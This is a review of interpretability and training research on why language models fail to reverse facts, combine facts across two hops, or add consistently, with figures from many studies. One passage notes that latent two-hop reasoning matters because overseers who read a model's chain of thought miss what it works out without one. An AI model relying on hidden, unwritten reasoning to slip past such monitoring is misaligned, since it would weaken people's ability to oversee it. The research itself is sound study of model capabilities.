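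Even then, the model could not identify a person from a birth date alone. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the other details, and the model seems to have learned to predict it from those details together. The gains on real facts were much smaller. When given the name of a celebrity's parent, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained on ordinary text, named the celebrity in a single attempt 0.9% of the time. Reverse training raised this to 3.6%.

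Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which predictions a model must practise in training to answer reverse questions. They trained two models to restore hidden words in statements of the form "A is B". BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, filled in the hidden words directly. Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model, received a copy with hidden words followed by the complete sentence. When the hidden words sometimes included A, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of the reverse questions about invented celebrities and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0%. When A was always visible, both scored 0%. So training must make the model predict A from the rest of the sentence, because access to the words on both sides is not enough.

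Coda-Forno and colleagues then checked whether the successful models used a single internal representation of each fact for both directions. Under both methods, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mostly confused this step with a step to another fact about the same entity. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately, but the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear link may exist.

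Such remedies may therefore succeed by teaching the model a second fact for each fact it reads, without teaching it that the two are equivalent. The same may be true of diffusion language models, which also learn by restoring hidden words. Ma and colleagues' result does not fit this explanation well, because their identity sentences never required the model to predict Alice from Bob. The conflict remains unresolved because the two groups used different models and methods.

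In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues proposed a remedy based on the fact that models can easily reverse facts in their prompt, but not facts learned in training. A model reads the training documents in its prompt and writes out inferences from them, which the researchers then add to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation in their tests, but it works by supplying the missing sentences and does not make the network derive the reverse direction from facts stated in one order.

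### One name in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the curse to how a network represents people and things. When a transformer reads the name Mary Stone, its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of that person. When it is about to produce the name, its upper layers form another representation. If nothing connects the two, training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" links Tom only to the second, while a later question about Mary Stone starts from the first. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of joining scattered information the binding problem.

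To test this idea, Wang and Sun replaced each entity's name with a single symbol that had its own learned vector. They trained each network on facts about one group of entities in both directions, and on facts about another group in one direction only. The facts used six pairs of inverse relations, such as "husband" and "wife". Standard transformers now learned to reverse the facts about the second group. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that the correct answer always came first. These scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best that any saved copy of the network reached on the test questions.

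The researchers then gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and let ten entities share each token. Accuracy fell to 0.0% in every version of the standard architecture they tried. They next changed the network to predict the internal representation of the answer instead of its tokens. With this change, the shallowest network scored 0.86, but the deepest scored only 0.23.

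Wang and Sun attribute the rest of the failure to interference between similar names. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and α and β the activity of the neurons that produce them. If one training step involves both people, a changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. The first term is the update that a should receive. The second is an update meant for b, and it disappears only if α · β is zero, which is the case when the two names activate different neurons. The experiments agree with this analysis. Performance dropped as more entities shared each part of a name, and improved when the researchers added a special layer that keeps names apart.

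This explanation is the most specific, and the only one that predicts success with symbols and failure with names. But the evidence comes from small networks and artificial names, and the repaired design requires researchers to know in advance where the network forms its representation of each entity.

### Training far beyond memorisation

If the reversal curse resembled grokking, it might disappear with enough extra training. Zhu and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained a 24-layer transformer for 3,000 epochs on 140 pairs of symbols in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. The network learned its training sentences almost perfectly but never did better than chance on the missing reversals.

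Wang and Sun also used single symbols, and their networks learned to reverse facts. They trained the networks for 3 million steps with weight decay, on at least 2,500 entities whose facts appeared in both directions. Counting repeats, that is at least 1.5 billion training sentences, compared with about a million for Zhu and colleagues. The contrast suggests that reversal needs more data, more training or both, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which. Wang and Sun's scores mostly rose with the number of entities. But a large supply of examples is not enough by itself. In one of Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests, ordinary next-token training from scratch on 39,800 of 40,000 possible sentences about 1,000 entities produced a network that gave almost no correct reversals of the rest.

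Wang and Sun report the best score from each run, but not how the score changed during training, so their networks may have learned to reverse facts soon after memorising them or much later. They also did not vary the weight decay.

There is no sign of delayed success for names of more than one token. When Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on the reversed instructions for 20 epochs, accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7% without improving. But grokking experiments usually run for far more than 20 epochs. Nobody seems to have kept training a network on facts with ordinary names long after it had memorised them, while testing it on the reverse questions throughout.

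### Stored but hard to recall

All these experiments ask a model to produce the missing name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, also let it choose. They fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with both open questions and multiple-choice questions that had four options. The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct are typical:

| Order in training | Question gives | Score, open question | Score, multiple choice |
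|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The score for open questions measures how many of the right words appear in the answer.

When a model had learned facts with the name first, the reversal curse disappeared in multiple-choice tests. The model could usually pick the name from a list, even though it could hardly ever produce the name from the description. When it had learned facts with the description first, it could produce the name without help but was barely better than chance at choosing it from four options.

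Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a bias towards starting from names when models recall facts about people. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. In every test, at least 70% of the recalled facts began with a name, even when the question gave only a description and the names were in the options. This works well after name-first training, because the model can recall the description that goes with each listed name and compare it with the question. That amounts to applying Bayes' rule to four candidates instead of every possible name. After description-first training, starting from a name doesn't help the model recall the description. For example, one model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed an underwater symphony. When asked to choose the composer from a list that included him, it wrongly recalled that the composer was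 Xavier Pendleton, another name on the list.

These were small models that had just learned a few dozen facts. Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern in much stronger models, with facts learned in pretraining. Their Wikipedia test covered 13 models. Direct questions asked for the entity that comes second in the source text, and reverse questions asked for the one that comes first. They tested each model only on facts it had encoded, at first without a chain of thought. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

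The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where the models could recognise answers that they could not produce. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In models trained to reason this way, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without it, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already encoded. Even with reasoning, the strongest models still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

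Recall depends on a fact's popularity as well as its direction. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Larger models encode more facts but can still fail to recall them. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share that it had encoded and could not recall without thinking grew, reaching as much as 40%.

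These results suggest that models in the original experiment had the knowledge but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues go further and conclude from the multiple-choice results that models have learned the association in both directions. This does not follow, because a model can check each option in the forward direction, as Lin and colleagues' models appear to have done. Thinking might help in a similar way, if the model proposes possible answers and then checks them.

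The size of the gap also depends on the model's training data. Pretraining text gives many well-known facts in both orders, which may be why GPT-5's disadvantage is only 9 points. Berglund and colleagues' invented facts appeared in one order only, and the reverse question made the right name no more likely than a random one. The model has stored such facts in a form that it can recall in only one direction. Answering in the other direction requires further training or reasoning at the time of the question, so "failed recall" should not be taken to mean that the model has a complete two-way association and only needs the right prompt.

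## Facts that are known but not combined: two-hop questions

A two-hop question takes two lookups, and the answer to the first is the subject of the second. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to combine two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call Lennon, whom the question does not name, the bridge entity. The two facts about him are atomic facts, and the answer is an inferred fact, which is one that follows from two or more atomic facts.

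Language models often answer both parts of a two-hop question correctly but get the whole question wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues documented this in 2022 with the GPT-3 models and called it the compositionality gap. For two functions f and g, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model correctly computes f(x) from x and g(f(x)) from f(x), but not g(f(x)) directly from x. The paper confirmed the finding in newer models and on a wider set of tasks, including translating a word's antonym into Spanish.

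With a chain of thought, a model can write "John Lennon" and then answer an ordinary question about him. Without one, it has to identify Lennon and recall his spouse before it writes its first word. The gap is therefore a failure of latent reasoning, which is done inside the network without written intermediate steps.

### Which facts a model can combine

A model may correctly name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* without combining two facts, because many articles that mention the song also mention her. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore fine-tuned models on invented facts. They cared about the result because people who supervise a model by reading its chain of thought will miss whatever it can work out without one.

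The researchers invented 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question about the spouse's birthplace, answered both with and without a chain of thought, so that a model could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts, and the missing two-hop questions were used as the test. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all did well with a chain of thought but performed at chance without one. Without it, the two open models, Llama and Qwen, assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another test answer.

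The result changed when the researchers varied how a model had acquired the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop answers without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one real and known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

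A model may answer two-hop questions about facts from the same document without doing two lookups. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in the training text, the model can learn to predict one directly from the other. The mixed pairs are better evidence. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No training text could have linked her to Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. Across 17 such datasets, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. A two-hop score of 20% is therefore well below what the model's knowledge would allow, but it shows that latent two-hop reasoning is possible.

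These results make claims based on real facts hard to interpret. A model may answer correctly because a training document stated the answer or contained both facts. It may fail with invented facts because of the artificial way it learned them, in which case the failure is weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. In all 17 datasets, the real fact was the one needed for the second lookup, which matters in light of later work.

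### When the bridge entity appears too late

A transformer has layers with separate weights, and it runs through them once, in a fixed order, for each token it produces. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which six open models found the bridge entity and the final answer. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, such as replying "Yoko Ono" to "the spouse of *Imagine* is". They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

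The researchers copied the model's internal state at the end of "the performer of *Imagine*" into another prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. Depending on the model, the description included the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) in 46–75% of the successful cases and 41–78% of the failures. So in many failures, the model had identified the bridge entity and went wrong afterwards. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question.

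If the bridge entity appears late, few layers remain for the second lookup, and these may not hold the fact that lookup needs. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at 11.9 when it failed. But one of the other models showed almost no difference, and in two others the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

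In a more direct test, Biran and colleagues took the internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the computation continue, so that the network could use its earlier layers again. This procedure, which they call back-patching, produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions that the models had got wrong. The standard was generous, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of combinations. Still, back-patching added no facts and changed no weights, so the models already had the knowledge and their ordinary order of computation had failed to retrieve it.

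### Two-hop questions and grokking

The closest link between grokking and a failure of language models comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts, far past the point of memorisation. Their standard set-up had 2,000 entities, each the subject of 20 facts linking it to other entities, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. The network received an entity and two relations, as in "*Imagine*, performer, spouse", and had to predict the entity at the end of the chain.

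The researchers set aside 5% of the atomic facts as out-of-distribution. The network learned each of these facts individually, but its training data contained no two-hop examples that used them. The other 95% were in-distribution, and the training data included many of the inferred facts that follow from them. The researchers could then test the network on new combinations of in-distribution facts, which had already appeared in other two-hop examples, and on combinations of out-of-distribution facts, which had appeared only individually.

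The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the in-distribution test questions correctly. With about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. This is grokking, and stronger weight decay made it happen sooner. But the network's accuracy on out-of-distribution questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

The speed of grokking depended on φ, the number of inferred facts in the training data divided by the number of in-distribution atomic facts. The run just described had a φ of 7.2. At a φ of 18, the network reached 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay disappeared. Increasing the number of entities while keeping φ fixed did not have this effect.

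Circuit efficiency explains this if one counts the facts that each solution must store. Let A be the number of atomic facts. A memorising circuit stores every atomic and every inferred fact separately, which makes

A + φA = (1 + φ)A.

A generalising circuit stores each atomic fact once for the first lookup and, where needed, again for the second, so it stores at most 2A facts. With 38,000 in-distribution facts and a φ of 7.2, memorising requires storing 311,600 facts, while generalising requires at most 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals and leaves their ratio unchanged, but raising φ increases only the number of facts that memorising requires.

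Wang and colleagues present this as correcting the idea of a critical dataset size, and suggest that the distribution of the data matters instead. The two ideas are compatible. The rule for modular addition takes a fixed amount of the network's capacity, so the number of examples determines whether learning the rule takes less capacity than memorising the answers. For two-hop questions, the generalising circuit also grows with the data, and the outcome depends on how often the training examples combine the facts.

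The researchers also traced how the network computed its answers by replacing individual internal states with states from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers found the bridge entity by about layer 5, and the upper layers used it to look up the final answer. When grokking began, the bridge entity was already present at layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer. The network had apparently memorised the answer for each combination of an entity and two relations. During grokking, the main change was that the network gradually learned to perform the second lookup.

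Grokking still occurred, though it took longer, when Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name that it partly shared with other entities, a change that had prevented generalisation to reversed facts. They did not report what happens when a network that has grokked continues training on too few inferred facts, so this work does not show whether the network would then lose the ability, as the efficiency theory would predict.

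### Why composition fails where comparison succeeds

The failure on out-of-distribution questions follows from where the network stores its facts. With *Imagine* as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. The computation passes through the eight layers once, from bottom to top.
2. The lower layers look up the performer of *Imagine*, so Lennon becomes available only at about layer 5.
3. The lookup of Lennon's spouse has to use the layers that remain. The lower layers may hold the fact, but the computation has already left them, and the upper layers cannot read their weights.
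4. When the network learns "Lennon, spouse, Ono" as a separate fact, Lennon is in the input from the start. The lower layers can therefore store the fact, and nothing in the training requires a copy higher up.
5. A copy in the upper layers reduces the loss only if some two-hop training example uses that fact for its second lookup. In-distribution facts appear in such examples, and out-of-distribution facts never do.

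The network finds the bridge entity but has no usable copy of the fact it needs next. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the bridge entity was present at layer 5 in the out-of-distribution test too. More training does not help because the network already fits all its training data, and storing a second copy of facts that no two-hop training example uses would not improve that fit.

A comparison task tested this explanation. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and was trained to identify which of two entities had the higher value or whether the values were equal. It again generalised only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. Comparison requires two facts, but the network can look up each one without the other. It did both lookups in its lower layers, at different positions in the input,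 and compared the values in higher layers. Facts learned only in isolation were therefore already stored in the lower layers, where the comparison needed them.

If models fail to combine facts because they store them separately for each lookup, giving the upper layers access to the same facts as the lower layers should fix the problem. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, so that facts stored for the first lookup were also available for the second. The network then learned to answer out-of-distribution two-hop questions, although much more slowly than in-distribution ones. Back-patching had a similar effect in Biran and colleagues' pretrained models, since it also let the models use the lower layers twice.

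In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the composition experiment, separately varying whether the fact needed for each lookup was in-distribution. Their network succeeded when both facts were in-distribution. Later in training, it also improved noticeably on questions where only the first fact was out-of-distribution. It never learned to answer questions where the second fact was out-of-distribution, whether or not the first was too.

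This pattern matches the results for invented facts in much larger models. Russ's spouse and Hay's birthplace were both absent from two-hop examples, and the models failed. Nadia's favourite language was also new, but the second lookup used a real fact about Scala, and pretraining text may well have combined that fact with others. The match is only suggestive, because Balesni and colleagues did not examine where their model stored the facts about programming languages.

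In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the facts for the first lookup, then only layers 12 to 24 on the facts for the second. Two-hop accuracy did not improve, even though the facts were stored in the right order. They suspect that a network represents Hay differently when it has just produced her as an answer than when her name appears in a question. The upper layers would then hold a fact about Hay but not retrieve it when the lower layers produce her as an answer. This resembles the explanation that attributes the reversal curse to one name having two roles.

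Zhang and colleagues found evidence for such a mismatch. When their network answered a single-fact question, the answer had already formed by layer 5, and the remaining layers did little more than translate it into an output. These layers had therefore never been trained to look up a fact from an internal representation of an entity. When the researchers trained the upper layers to do this, using separate facts presented as internal states and no two-hop examples, accuracy rose substantially on the questions the network had failed. Running the computation twice through the same four layers, as in Wang and colleagues' repair, led to success on all four combinations of facts.

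Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version of comparison, in which the training data left out some entities' attributes and the network had to infer them from comparisons with other entities. It scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, where guessing would score 33.3%. We can't judge current systems by this gap, because the two large models date from 2024 and the small network was trained on little besides this task. But the result shows how much a network can derive from its training data without writing out intermediate steps.

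### An attempt with facts from Wikipedia

Real data seldom combine facts as densely as these experiments do. An atomic fact that ends at Michelle Obama can begin as many two-hop chains as there are facts about her. So if entities have b facts each on average, φ for two-hop chains cannot rise much above b. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) derived this limit in *Grokking in the Wild* and measured a φ of about 0.5 in a dataset of questions based on Wikipedia, far below the 3.6 at which Wang and colleagues had seen slow grokking.

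They raised the ratio by having a language model generate more facts and questions, some of them false. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, the training data grew to 1,000 atomic and 8,000 inferred facts. For composition questions it grew to 800 and 5,000. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps, and report the best of three runs:

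| Test | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, expanded data | 100% | 93% |
| Out-of-distribution, expanded data | 96% | 7% |
| Out-of-distribution, original data | 59% | 3% |

The 95–100% accuracy in the paper's abstract is for the comparison questions. On composition questions about facts that the network had seen only in isolation, accuracy barely improved and showed no late rise. Abramov and colleagues suggest that complex relations are harder to learn even with added data, but the layer argument predicts this difference between the two tasks. Generating more questions can produce generalisation over the facts those questions use, but it does not train an ordinary transformer to store the remaining facts where a second lookup could reach them.

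The expanded data consisted of short, uniform statements. When the researchers used full Wikipedia paragraphs instead, the network learned more slowly and improved less on out-of-distribution questions, even comparison questions.

### How the need for data grows

Longer chains require far more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The training data contained every atomic fact, and the test used new combinations of relations and people. In the larger of their two datasets, there were 100 people to start from and 20 possible relations at each hop. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that brought accuracy above 80%:

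| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Each further hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. The models did generalise, since the share of possible questions they had to see fell from a half to an eighth as hops were added. Accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from only 6.3% with 1,000,000 training questions to 100% with 2,000,000. More data also sped up learning. On three-hop questions, a model trained on 400,000 examples reached 100% by step 5,000, when a model trained on 200,000 was still at about 10%. Both effects resemble results from the grokking experiments, although the thresholds are rough because few dataset sizes were tested.

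This growth comes more from the number of possible combinations than from the number of lookups. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, the same number that had been enough for two-hop questions. Training on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2,000,000 to 100,000. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only modestly.

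Inside a successful four-hop model, each intermediate person appeared in turn from shallower to deeper layers. Yao and colleagues prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer whose attention does not depend on the starting person needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where k is the number of hops, p the precision in bits, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. The required depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of hops. But as a practical limit the bound is very weak. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it asks for a second layer only beyond a million hops.

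All these test questions were in-distribution in Wang and colleagues' sense, because the training questions had already used the same facts in other chains. The figures therefore show what the easier kind of generalisation requires.

### Two and three hops in recent models

Models learn to combine facts slowly during ordinary pretraining. A later part of the series *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with a question that needs no stored knowledge. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Other architectures did no better than chance.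 Placing facts in the prompt therefore helps only a model that has already learned to combine them.

The strongest commercial models do considerably better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions built from real facts that are unlikely to occur together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

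| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Newer models were not always better, as Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4. These measurements date from around the start of 2026.

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Because it helps without adding layers, a shortage of layers is probably not the only obstacle.

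The Gemini results have an additional uncertainty because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore wrote the start of the model's reply himself and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. He considers it possible, though unlikely, that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text. The scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% instead of 60%.

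Greenblatt also asked models to add the answers to several separate questions, such as a person's age at death and the number of symphonies a composer wrote. The models did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts. As in the comparison task, the lookups do not depend on each other, so the model can do them at the same time.

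## Arithmetic that works on some numbers and not on others

Someone who can work out 23 + 45 can also work out 67 + 88, because the procedure is the same, but language models are less consistent. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, requiring them to answer immediately. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. All three were less accurate on larger numbers.

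When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all multiples of 10. In these errors the last digit is right but the size of the number is wrong, which suggests that the models work out the two separately.

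Researchers can also use addition to test directly whether the circuits from small grokking experiments exist in pretrained models. Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a small network adds by rotation, so researchers knew what to look for.

### Short waves and long waves

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model then answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. The researchers converted its internal state after each layer into a prediction. The predictions from layers 20 to 30 were rarely exact but often within 10 of the right answer.

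Each layer raises or lowers the scores of the possible answers. Zhou and colleagues split these contributions into waves along the number line. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with some much longer ones. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, a wave of period 10 raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a wave of period 520 raises those of numbers near 108.

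The model needs both short and long waves. Suppose that each wave has a height of 1 and peaks at 108. At 107, the period-2 wave has dropped to −1, but the period-520 wave is still at 0.9999. At 98, every short wave is back at 1, because all their periods divide evenly into ten, while the period-520 wave has fallen to 0.993. So the short waves settle the last digit and the long waves settle the rough size. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied needed no estimate of size, because its numbers wrapped around at 113. (The short periods also suit only the decimal system. They would not give the last digit of a sum in base 9.)

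To check that the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed them from the output of its attention layers, its feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) or both. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also changed as expected. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

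The short waves come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on addition alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy but had no such waves, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small trained the same way reached only 54.0%, but it learned much faster and reached 100% when given a pretrained model's vectors for number tokens. This resembles the finding that models learn modular addition without the grokking delay if the numbers come in a more helpful form. A pretrained model already has a circular arrangement of numbers when fine-tuning begins, so it does not have to learn one from sums alone.

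### Numbers on a helix

GPT-2-XL had practised addition, so its method might be a product of the fine-tuning. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without any such practice. They found that the internal state for a number a is close to

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

where C is a matrix fitted to the data and the cosine and sine terms repeat for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this describes a helix. Each number is a little further round than the last, like a step on a spiral staircase, and also a little higher.

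A good fit does not prove that the model uses the helix to add, so the researchers intervened. They ran GPT-J on one sum, such as 12 + 30, and then on the same sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the state for the first number with the point on the helix for 12. If the model uses the helix, the score for the answer 42 should rise.

The score rose by 7.21 at the most responsive layer, compared with 8.34 when the researchers inserted the real state for 12. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. When the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers, it also worked for the other 20%. Erasing the helix from the state did about as much damage as erasing the whole state.

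GPT-J appears to add in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as points on the helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both points to the last token of the question.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the point for a + b.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 convert that point into scores for the possible answers.

This is the same general method as in the small network, with a linear part added to represent the number's size. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J combines the two points, so the idea that it multiplies sines and cosines remains a guess. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may also use other methods. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses.

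Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's answers that are 10 too low to the model's last step. The scores for possible answers have a strong wave of period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to slope downwards as numbers get larger, which would explain why GPT-J more often answered too low. Forgetting to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but then these errors should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they were not.

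### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than on one algorithm or memorised sums. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but together the rules give 158 the highest score.

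About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on questions to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same question reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

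Arithmetic may also fail on some numbers because the model's rules give the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the questions it got wrong, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But together those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. For instance, a neuron for even numbers may fail to respond to some of them. The difference in support was small, so it can't account for every error.

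The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 can be described either as a rule or as part of a wave of period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b, with the same periods as the helix. The removal experiments fit both accounts, because removing part of a wave would also harm some sums more than others. The accounts differ on whether the neurons carry out one procedure that covers all numbers equally. The gaps in the rules are evidence against such a procedure, at least in Llama3-8B.

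Nikankin and colleagues also traced how these rules develop, using copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during pretraining. The rules appeared gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and arithmetic depended on them throughout. They found no sign of an older mechanism giving way to a newer one, as memorised answers do in grokking. But they began at step 23,000, the earliest at which the model was already good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any memorisation of sums before then.

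### Two paths to 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced how its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified features, meaning patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, and followed how these affect each other. The model used two paths at the same time:

- **Last digit.** One feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. It leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.
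- **Rough size.** Less precise features respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60. They lead to a feature for sums near 92.

The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The estimate need not be exact, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 for any estimate between 90 and 100. But an estimate of 88 would give 85, and an estimate of 103 would give 105. A failure in this path therefore produces an error of 10, like most of GPT-J's errors. If the last-digit path fails instead, the model is left with an answer near 92, such as 94 or 96. Zhou and colleagues produced these two kinds of error in GPT-2-XL by removing the long or short waves.

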